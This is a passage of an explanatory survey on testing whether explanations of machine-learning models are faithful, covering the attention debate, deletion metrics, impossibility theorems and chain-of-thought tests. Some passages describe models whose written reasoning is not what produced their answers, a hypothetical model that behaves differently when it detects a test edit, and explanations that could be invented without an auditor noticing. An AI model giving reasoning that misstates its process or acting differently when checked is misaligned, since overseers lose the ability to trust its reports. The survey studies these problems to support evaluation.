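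Lyu and colleagues don't recommend robustness as a test of faithfulness, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to understand. Robustness seems hard to defend as a necessary condition for explanations of individual answers, because some of the models most in need of explanation respond erratically to small changes.

Manna and Sett's test relies on the opposite requirement, that an explanation must change when the answer does, but this also has exceptions. The film program's rule completely explains every score the program gives, and it stays the same whether a review scores 0 or 1.

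### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights are faithful explanations. The weights are appealing as explanations because they are part of the model's own calculation. For each input, the model uses these weights, which are positive and add up to 1, to take a weighted average of its word representations.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two conditions. The first was that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In models that read the text in both directions, the average correlation with gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about baseball and hockey. In simpler models that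 process each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both.

The difference likely arises because, in a model that reads the whole text, the representation at one word also contains information about its neighbors. A large weight on that position therefore needn't mean the word itself mattered.

Jain and Wallace's second condition was that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible, so highlighting either would be misleading.

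In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the model would never have produced the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted them by hand, separately for each text, and had cut the link between the weights and the parts of the model that calculate them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention could provide one explanation even if others were possible.

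They ran four experiments of their own:

- They fixed all the attention weights to be equal. Performance on news articles barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these models hardly needed attention and were poor test cases. On diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. On one set of film reviews the weights were similar each time, but for patients without diabetes they varied a great deal even though nobody had tampered with them.
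- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbors. On diabetes records it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights.
- They trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. On diabetes records the simpler network scored only 0.503 with these new weights, although on anemia records they worked as well as the originals.

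Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace rely on the prediction assumption, because they look for different explanations of the same decision by one model. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, because they ask whether a second complete model could make the same predictions with different attention.

Both assumptions can fail. If changing the attention weights doesn't change the output, the model didn't need those weights, but it may still have used them. The film program can use the word "great" even when deleting it wouldn't change the output. And if a second model makes the same predictions with different attention weights, the two models may reach them differently, in which case both sets of weights could be faithful. The experiment with the simpler network shows that the original weights contain useful information about the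 task, but not that they explain the original model's answers.

Jain and Wallace's correlations are harder to dismiss, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of their paper convincing. If someone claims that attention weights show the effect of deleting each word, but ranking words by attention barely matches ranking them by that effect, the claim is wrong. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides wanted to know which input words mattered most, and recommends methods designed to measure that, such as gradients. This is sensible advice, although those methods also fail some of the tests above. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

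### What a failed test rules out

Most of the conditions are necessary for some explanations and not for others:

| Condition | Counterexample | Where it remains necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, same explanation | Two versions of the film program | Explanations of how outputs depend on inputs |
| Credit for a difference from the baseline | Gradient where the function is flat | Attributions that divide up that difference |
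| No change after a shift that the model cancels | Baseline of zeros turns from black to white | Explanations whose baseline, if any, moves with the data |
| Change after randomization | Lower layers or skip connections keep working | Methods meant to show what a model learned, as a yes-or-no check |
| Agreement in sign | Film program with a penalty for gushing | Scores for the effect of one deletion |
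| Stability under small changes | "A great film" and "A wonderful film" | No general class of explanations |

To use the table, we have to know what an explanation is meant to describe, and a heat map doesn't include that information. The same numbers could be meant as the effect of deleting each word, as shares of a total, or as a record of what the model used.

A failure can also be hard to interpret when the condition does apply. If a method gives two different explanations where they should match, at least one must be wrong, but we don't know which. The model may also contribute to the failure. In Liu and colleagues' sign test, integrated gradients failed 4% of the time on one model and 23% on another. The method may be worse at describing the second model, or the second model may respond more strangely when words are missing. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they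 couldn't find an experiment that distinguished a bad explanation method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models trained to resist small changes, and excluding answers in which the model has little confidence. Both steps make the model more likely to reason similarly about similar inputs, although neither guarantees it. Results from unusually stable models also may not hold for other models.

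Researchers can draw firmer conclusions when they design the experiment so that the assumption holds. Kindermans and colleagues knew that their two networks performed the same calculations after the first step, and Yona and Greenfeld knew that only the espresso could determine the label. But they had to construct the network or the task themselves, whereas people who need explanations usually have to work with an existing model.

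## Can any test show that an explanation is faithful?

A necessary test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but only a sufficient test could prove that it is faithful. A universal test would have to be both necessary and sufficient. A short argument shows that no test can be both if it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Neither this argument nor the best-known impossibility theorems about explanations apply to every kind of test.

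### Consistent answers

Researchers usually test a language model's written explanations of its own answers by changing the input and comparing what the model writes before and after. In one test, Atanasova and colleagues insert words into a question. The explanation fails if the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. In another, they turn the explanation into a new input, and the explanation fails if the model then gives a different answer. Turpin and colleagues add a suggested answer to the question and, when the model follows the suggestion, check whether its explanation mentions it.

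Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's own outputs, rather than faithfulness, because they compare outputs with other outputs and ignore how the model produced them. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model might produce an answer and a matching explanation in different ways. They include their own measure, CC-SHAP, in this criticism.

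A model can pass a faithfulness test simply by ignoring the text the test inserts. Parcalabescu and Frank asked GPT-2, an old language model, 100 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It answered 37% correctly, when guessing would get about 33%. It also passed the suggested-answer test on all 100, because it doesn't react to such insertions, so its perfect score isn't evidence of whether its written reasoning was accurate.

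A pass is also provisional, because the next change to the input might reveal an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank recall that it took researchers some time to notice that systems trained on this kind of question could often answer correctly without seeing the first sentence. They compare current tests to a police interrogation, which may go on for hours before the suspect slips up. They hope for a test more like a lie detector, which measures internal signs.

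Self-consistency may not even be necessary for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank remark that a model could contradict itself while using the same parameters for its answer and its explanation. If faithfulness meant that both came from the same computation, this model would be faithful but fail a self-consistency test. The objection is weaker if faithfulness means accuracy, since sharing parameters doesn't make an explanation accurate.

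Accurate explanations can also fail Atanasova and colleagues' first test. Suppose the film program reads only the first ten words of a review, and "great" is the tenth. Inserting "honestly" at the start moves "great" to eleventh place, and the score falls from 0.6 to 0. An accurate explanation of the new score is that the first ten words include none of the words the program looks for. This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "honestly". Parcalabescu and Frank report that Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in language models, where an inserted word can shift the model's focus to other parts of the input.

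### Two models with the same outputs

Two versions of the film program show the limit on black-box tests. Version A looks for "great" first, and version B looks for "wonderful" first. Each skips the second word if it finds the first. Our review contains both words, and one possible explanation of the result is "The program found 'great' and never looked for 'wonderful'."

1. A and B give the same score to every possible review.
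2. The explanation is true of A and false of B. If faithfulness means accuracy about how the program reached its score, the explanation is faithful for A and unfaithful for B.
3. A black-box test may use the explanation and the program's scores for any number of reviews, but nothing else.
4. The explanation and all the scores are the same in both cases, so the test must give the same verdict.
5. If the test passes the explanation, it has passed an unfaithful explanation of B and isn't sufficient. If it fails the explanation, it has failed a faithful explanation of A and isn't necessary.

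So no black-box test can be both necessary and sufficient for every model. Running more reviews through the program doesn't help, because the tester can already see every score. Randomizing the test doesn't help either. If it passes the explanation with probability *p*, it is wrong about B with probability *p* and wrong about A with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Grading the explanation instead of passing or failing it doesn't help, because both versions must get the same grade.

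A black-box test could still be sufficient, but it would have to reject any explanation that is false of some other model with the same outputs. Only explanations of how the outputs depend on the inputs could pass, so the test would reject every true account of the order in which the program looked for its words.

Mohammad and colleagues prove a version of this limit for chains of thought. They consider detectors that change the question or the written reasoning in certain ways and record the model's responses. If two models respond identically to every change, the detector must give them the same score, even if one model's answer comes from its written reasoning and the other's doesn't, because the score depends only on the responses. The theorem doesn't establish that two such language models exist.

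Whether a test can distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations depends on what the test changes. One model might read its answer off its written reasoning, while another settles on an answer first and then writes matching reasoning that it never uses. The two might respond identically whenever we change the question. If we edit the reasoning instead, only the first model's answer changes, so Mohammad and colleagues suggest a wider range of changes as one way around the limit. But a third model could settle on its answer first and follow the written reasoning only when it detects an edit. It would respond to our edits just as the first model does. A universal test has to work for every model, including this one, even though there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce it.

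Philosophers of science face a similar problem. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if a network trained by scientists predicted a natural phenomenon perfectly, this wouldn't show that it works in the same way as the phenomenon, because comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't take the phenomenon's structure into account. Scientists need further evidence, such as independent theory or results from systems whose structure they already know. Further evidence can also help us test explanations. If we know that the film program's author always checks words in alphabetical order, we can accept the explanation above, since "great" comes before "wonderful". But then we are relying on what we know about the author's habits as well as on the scores.

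### What the argument leaves open

The argument assumes that faithfulness is about the model's procedure. Someone who only wants to know how the outputs depend on the inputs can reject that assumption. The statement "Deleting both 'great' and 'wonderful' lowers the score by 0.6" is true of both versions, and anyone who can run the program can check it.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness in this behavioral way. One of their requirements is consistency, which roughly means that inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. They show how to estimate how well a black-box system meets their requirements and how many examples the estimate requires.

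Even behavioral claims can be hard to check in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, imagine a company that gives each job applicant a decision and an explanation. The explanation is a simple rule, together with a region of similar applicants for whom the rule is supposed to match the model. An auditor collects many applicants' decisions and explanations and estimates

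local loss = share of applicants in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree.

To estimate this, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region covers one applicant in a million, a pool of 10,000 applicants will contain an average of 0.01 from the region, so the auditor will usually have nobody to check the rule against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data as the regions get smaller, and they note that regions often shrink exponentially as the number of features grows. With regions this small, the company could invent its explanations without being caught.

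Auditing would be easier if the auditor could run the model on invented applicants, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving auditors fuller access. They also consider a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trusting the company. A perfect result is always possible if the region contains only the applicant, but then she learns nothing from the explanation beyond the decision.

The argument also doesn't apply to white-box tests. The two versions of the film program have different code, so a test based on the code can produce different results for them. With neural networks, testers first have to restrict the mapping from activity to concepts, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a good test with a restricted mapping.

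### Theorems about attributions

Researchers have proved several other limits on explanations, under names such as "impossibility" and "no free lunch". These theorems concern what we can infer from attributions or how stable attributions can be, and none rules out a test of faithfulness.

#### Guessing behavior from an attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

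Suppose two lenders score applicants by a single number *x*, their income in tens of thousands of dollars:

- Lender A's score is *x*/2.
- Lender B's score is 2*x* up to *x* = 1 and 3 − *x* after that.

Both lenders would give an applicant with *x* = 2 a score of 1 and an applicant with no income a score of 0. With no income as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both lenders. But if the first applicant earned slightly more, her score would rise with lender A and fall with lender B, and she can't see this difference from the attributions.

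The general theorem concerns a user who wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature varies within a certain range around its current value. It has two main assumptions. The feature must vary continuously, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the range. The possible models must also include functions that behave in either way inside the range and are made of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this. Then any rule for deciding between the two behaviors from the attribution alone satisfies

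specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule's sensitivity is the probability that it reports the second behavior when that behavior is present, and its specificity is the probability that it does not report the second behavior when the first is present. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no such rule can do better than guessing.

Both probabilities are for the worst case among all possible models, and the models people actually train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to guess whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than random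 guessing on images.

The attributed value of 1 is correct for both lenders, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of a small raise. A test would be right to confirm the value, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether earning more would help.

She could find out by running the model with a slightly higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for a well-defined question, such as whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. They assume that the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. Trying *n* random values then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

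1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If ten features can move together, a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 tries, which is still feasible for many models.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of one prediction reveals about a model's other predictions. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions that the original prediction alone left possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function's slope could start to change immediately away from the explained input. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Having any finite number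 of such explanations doesn't solve the problem.

Both kinds of explanation become informative if we know the model is simple enough. For example, suppose the gradient is 3 and the second derivative is never larger than 1 in size. If we increase the feature by 0.1, the output must rise by 0.3, give or take 0.005. Without the limit on the second derivative, the output could change by any amount. The theorem suggests that explanations should come with guarantees about the model, such as a limit on how sharply its outputs can change.

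#### No free lunch

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, approximate the model with a simpler one, usually a linear function. The methods differ in how they measure the error and in the neighborhood of inputs where the simpler model is meant to match the original.

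The function from the previous section, which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat, shows why the neighborhood matters. The constant 1 is a perfect approximation near *x* = 2 but is wrong by 1 at *x* = 0. Even the best straight line for the whole range from 0 to 2, 0.25 + 0.5*x*, is wrong by up to 0.25.

Han and colleagues' theorem generalizes this example. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any allowed simple model can achieve. If an explanation fits well in one neighborhood, there is another where its largest error is at least *d*. They prove this by finding an input where the error is that large and building a neighborhood that includes it.

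That second neighborhood may not matter to anyone. For example, an applicant who earns $20,000 may have no interest in how the model treats people with no income. The theorem also rules nothing out when the model is itself one of the allowed simple models, because *d* is then zero. Once we choose a neighborhood and a measure of error, the best approximation is well defined and we can test for it. But the theorem does rule out a single explanation that is best in every neighborhood, so two tests that use different neighborhoods can rank explanations differently without either being wrong.

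#### Rankings that change after retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance when some of the features are correlated. They prove, with a proof checked by computer, that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the attribution scores of each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model trained in the same way.
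- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

The theorem requires that training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one credit model relies more on income and another more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it must put income first for both models, which contradicts the second model's scores.

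This is a problem for anyone who publishes a ranking from a single model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. But their theorem is about stability across models rather than tests. It treats the attribution scores as given, so a ranking counts as faithful even if the scores misrepresent the model. Someone explaining a single model can also give up stability and keep the other two properties.

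Impossibility theorems are easy to misreport. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about how little we can infer from methods that are complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

### Must every explanation be partly wrong?

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful explanations exist because explanations lose information. They argue from the pigeonhole principle that if there are fewer possible explanations than possible reasoning processes, some different processes must share an explanation. They conclude that the explanation and the reasoning will differ for some inputs.

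That doesn't follow for every kind of explanation, because an incomplete statement can still be true. The film program gives "A moving film" 0.4 and "A great and moving film" 1.0. In both cases, the program added 0.4 because the review contains "moving". That explanation is true of both reviews, even though it leaves out part of how the program scored the second.

The argument is much stronger when the explanation is supposed to stand in for the whole model, because any substitute that doesn't compute the same function as the model must be wrong for at least one input. Suppose we explain the program with the simpler rule "1.0 if the review contains 'great' and 'moving', otherwise 0". The rule outputs 0 for "A wonderful and moving film", but the program outputs 1.0.

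Leaving things out can also make a true explanation misleading. If a lender refuses an applicant and tells her only a minor reason, it has said nothing false, but she will reasonably assume that she has heard the main reason. Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful therefore depends on what the explanation is supposed to cover. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument shows that a short explanation can't cover everything about a complicated model, but not that a more limited explanation has to be wrong.

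Jacovi and Goldberg prefer degrees of faithfulness for a practical reason. Researchers kept using counterexamples to prove that one method after another was unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely without teaching anyone much. They left the details of their approach as a challenge to other researchers.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a paper on networks that process graphs, uses one such graded measure. It combines two numbers. *S* is high if the prediction stays the same when we change everything outside the explanation, and *N* is high if the prediction changes when we change the explanation itself. The degree of faithfulness is their harmonic mean:

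degree = 2*SN* / (*S* + *N*)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a good result on one can't make up for a very poor result on the other.

We can adapt this to rationales for the film review by deleting words. *S* is the score when only the rationale remains, and *N* is the drop in the score when we delete the rationale. For "great" and "moving", *S* is 1, but *N* is only 0.4 because "wonderful" remains. The degree is therefore 0.57. For "great", "wonderful" and "moving" together, *S*, *N* and the degree are all 1.

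The longer rationale deserves the higher grade if we want to know which words the score depends on. But the shorter rationale describes what version A did more accurately than the longer one does, and what version B did less accurately, and it gets 0.57 for both. A graded black-box measure can be useful, but giving a number instead of a verdict doesn't remove the limit on black-box tests.

### Do many passes add up?

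Perhaps no single test has to be sufficient. Lyu and colleagues recommend using several kinds of test, and Manna and Sett favor running several necessary ones. Passing each test could make it more likely that an explanation is faithful, even if no test proves that it is.

Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and a test passes 95% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations, 95 faithful and 60 unfaithful ones will pass. Passing the test therefore raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.5 to 95/155, or about 0.61.

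If we run *n* tests like this and their errors are independent, the probability after *n* passes is

0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 0.60ⁿ).

At the other extreme, the tests could be fully correlated, so that they always give the same result. Passing the second test then adds no evidence beyond passing the first.

| Tests passed | Probability of being faithful, independent tests | Probability of being faithful, fully correlated tests | Faithful explanations that would pass all the independent tests |
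|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 60% |

Passing ten independent tests would be strong evidence that an explanation is faithful. But requiring all ten passes would reject 40% of faithful explanations, so the combined test would be nearly sufficient and far from necessary.

Real tests probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. Tests that delete words can all go wrong for the same reason, since the model may respond strangely to broken sentences. Black-box tests also share a limitation that running more of them can't overcome. If an explanation is true of version A and false of version B, every black-box test is equally likely to pass it for either version. If the two versions are considered equally likely at the start, the probability that the explanation is faithful is still 0.5 after it passes a hundred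 of these tests.

The 95% and 60% pass rates are invented, as is the assumption that half of all explanations are faithful. To measure the pass rates, we would need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, and ordinary models don't provide that ground truth. If 90% of unfaithful explanations passed each test rather than 60%, three independent passes would raise the probability that an explanation is faithful to only 54%, instead of 80%. The pass rate for unfaithful explanations could also climb over time, since developers can tune explanations to score well on popular tests, such as those that delete words.

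## How have tests that delete parts of the input been repaired?

The obvious way to check whether a word mattered is to delete it and see how the model's score changes. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, tests that change the input and compare the model's response with the explanation are among the most influential in the field. These tests have also drawn much criticism. Researchers have repaired one defect after another since 2015, and nearly every repair has needed a new assumption.

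### Deletion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to judge heat maps without relying on people's impressions of them. They treat a heat map as a ranking of an image's regions, overwrite the regions one at a time from the highest-ranked down, and record the model's score after each step. If the heat map has found the regions that matter, the score should fall steeply. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop over *L* steps:

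AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × the sum of [f(*x*) − f(*xₖ*)] for *k* = 0 to *L*

Here *x* is the original image and *xₖ* is the image after *k* steps. Samek and colleagues overwrote 100 small squares in each image, or 15.7% of its area, with random colors and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections.

We can do the same with the film program by deleting its three words in different orders:

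| Order of deletion | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| moving, great, wonderful | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.45 |
| great, wonderful, moving | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 |
| great, moving, wonderful | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.35 |

Swapping "great" and "wonderful" makes no difference, so these are the only possible results. The ranking with the lowest AOPC accurately describes version A, which got 0.6 from "great" and 0.4 from "moving" and did not check for "wonderful" while "great" was present. Deletion curves assume linearity, and the film program violates that assumption because version A finds "wonderful" once "great" is deleted.

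The results of deletion tests also depend on what replaces the deleted part. Samek and colleagues chose random colors because they consider a region relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score. But a patch of colored noise is unusual in a photograph, so the model's reaction to it may have little to do with what the patch covers.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, brought deletion to rationales. For a text *x*, a rationale *r* and a model whose confidence in its original answer is *m*, they define

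sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*).

Sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high, since a high comprehensiveness score means the model is much less confident without the rationale. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into five rationales, containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and average their scores.

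For two one-word rationales of our film review, the scores are:

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "moving" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"Great" is the better rationale by sufficiency and the worse one by comprehensiveness because "great" and "wonderful" are redundant. If every word contributed independently, it would add as much alone as its deletion takes away, and the two scores would always rank rationales in the same order. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) suggests that redundancy also causes misleading results in tests that remove steps from a model's written reasoning, since a model that really solved a problem can work out the missing step again.

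Both scores are correct for the film program, because one measures what the word can do alone and the other measures what the program can do without it. DeYoung and colleagues report both, but say they don't claim to have found the best metrics and that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. Many later papers used the two scores less cautiously.

### Retraining after deletion

A language model trained on complete reviews may never have seen a text containing only the word "great". Researchers call such a text an out-of-distribution input. A drop in confidence on it is hard to interpret, because the model may have lost information it needed or may respond badly to broken text.

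Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color. An image classifier that correctly classified 76.68% of the original photographs got only 0.5% of the damaged ones right. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on photographs damaged the same way, and these were right 63.53% of the time. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first classifier couldn't use it.

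RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) repairs the deletion test by adding retraining. For each explanation method, it ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color, and trains five new networks on the result. The better the method, the more the new networks' accuracy should fall.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tried ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. It used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

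Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp did no better than a random ranking on photographs. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs by testing a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore assumes that the new networks need the same information as the old one. Suppose reviewers who write "moving" usually also write "tears", a word our film program ignores. If we delete "moving" from every review and train a new program, the new program can learn to use "tears" instead and do nearly as well. By ROAR's measure, "moving" would seem unimportant, although the original program depended on it.

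Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting more and more features and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy, which would show that the last feature in a redundant group has been deleted. This test shows which features of the data carry the same information, but not which of them the original model used.

### The shape of the hole

Deleting pixels can also add information. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it. A new network can then get every answer right from the position of the painted patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the good heat map gets a bad result.

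Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. Let *C* be the correct class, *M* the mask (the record of which pixels are gone) and *x′* the altered image. Then

I(*x′*; *C*) = I(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *x′*).

The left side is what a new network can learn about the class from the altered image, which largely determines the network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image, and it offsets the second. When every missing pixel has the same color, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second term.

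The masks leaked a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks without any pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

One repair hides the deletion by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. The four nearest neighbors have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. The repair was checked by comparing two versions of the test, one that removes the most important pixels first and one that removes the least important first. The two versions should roughly agree about which explanation methods are best. The rank correlation between their results was −0.01, or no agreement, when missing pixels were filled with a single color, and 0.61 with the new filling.

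The repair also changed how one method scored. Hooker and colleagues had found that averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of an image made them worse than a random ranking. Rong and colleagues, using a different set of images, also found this method the worst of four variants when they removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with one color, but it was the best of the four with the new filling. The method's masks had revealed the class almost 80% of the time, so its poor results may have come from outlining the object too well.

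Because the filled-in images look more natural, Rong and colleagues could also drop the retraining, so their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), examines the original model again. Skipping the retraining hardly changed the rankings (the correlation was 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other) and cut the time to evaluate one method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

But ROAD treats a blurred patch as if it contained no information, and a pixel's neighbors often reveal a good deal about it. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased in favor of blurry attributions. A likely reason is that removing pixels according to a blurry heat map deletes solid blocks of the image, which are hard to reconstruct, while using a sharp one deletes scattered pixels whose neighbors remain. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their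 two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Those two methods may have won because they identified what mattered to the network, or only because what they removed was harder to reconstruct.

Agreement between the two orders of removal doesn't settle this, because both could share the bias. Rong and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method could be particularly good at finding the pixels that don't matter.

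Some researchers have stopped looking for a neutral replacement for the deleted input. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one, although combining settings can't remove a bias they all share. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) accepts that every way of altering an image biases the result, and presents its scores as faithfulness under one procedure. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote AOPC to make the choice of replacement values an explicit part of the metric. This is more honest than leaving the choice in a footnote, but it also means that two researchers who both report "AOPC" may have measured different things.

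### Training the model on fragments

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that if we replace some words and a trained model's confidence drops, the replacement must be the cause, because nothing else changed. They therefore reject the usual objection to testing models on unfamiliar inputs. A model familiar with such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model from the one being tested.

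Another objection to deletion tests is that they measure how a model responds to inputs unlike any in its training data. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from that data, but its response to such unfamiliar inputs depends largely on accidents, such as its random starting weights. Suppose a model classifies single words as positive or negative, and we "delete" a word by replacing it with a blank symbol that never appeared in training. If the model gives "great" a score of 0.9 and the blank 0.2, the word's comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With different starting weights, the blank might score 0.7, and the comprehensiveness would be only 0.2, even if the model had learned the same thing about "great".

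To repair deletion tests, Hase and colleagues train the model on each text together with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of deleting a word, such as cutting it out or replacing it with a blank, which had sometimes reached ten points or more.

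Faithfulness scores often got worse when models were trained on fragments of text. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues tried many random rationales for each text and kept the one with the highest comprehensiveness. Those rationales averaged 55.8 points out of 100 for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on fragments. The researchers think it is easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme when the model wasn't trained on fragments. If so, much of the higher score came from the unfamiliar input rather than from the quality of the rationales.

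Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single explanation of the model that people will use, provided its developers adopt the training from the start. It doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. The training might also change how the model processes complete texts. Training that often leaves only a tenth of the words favors a model that relies slightly on many words over one that relies heavily on a few.

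### Damaging words instead of deleting them

Another way to avoid broken text is to leave every word in place and alter it slightly. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, which we can change by any amount. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, look for the smallest change to the embeddings of the highest-ranked words that makes the model change its answer:

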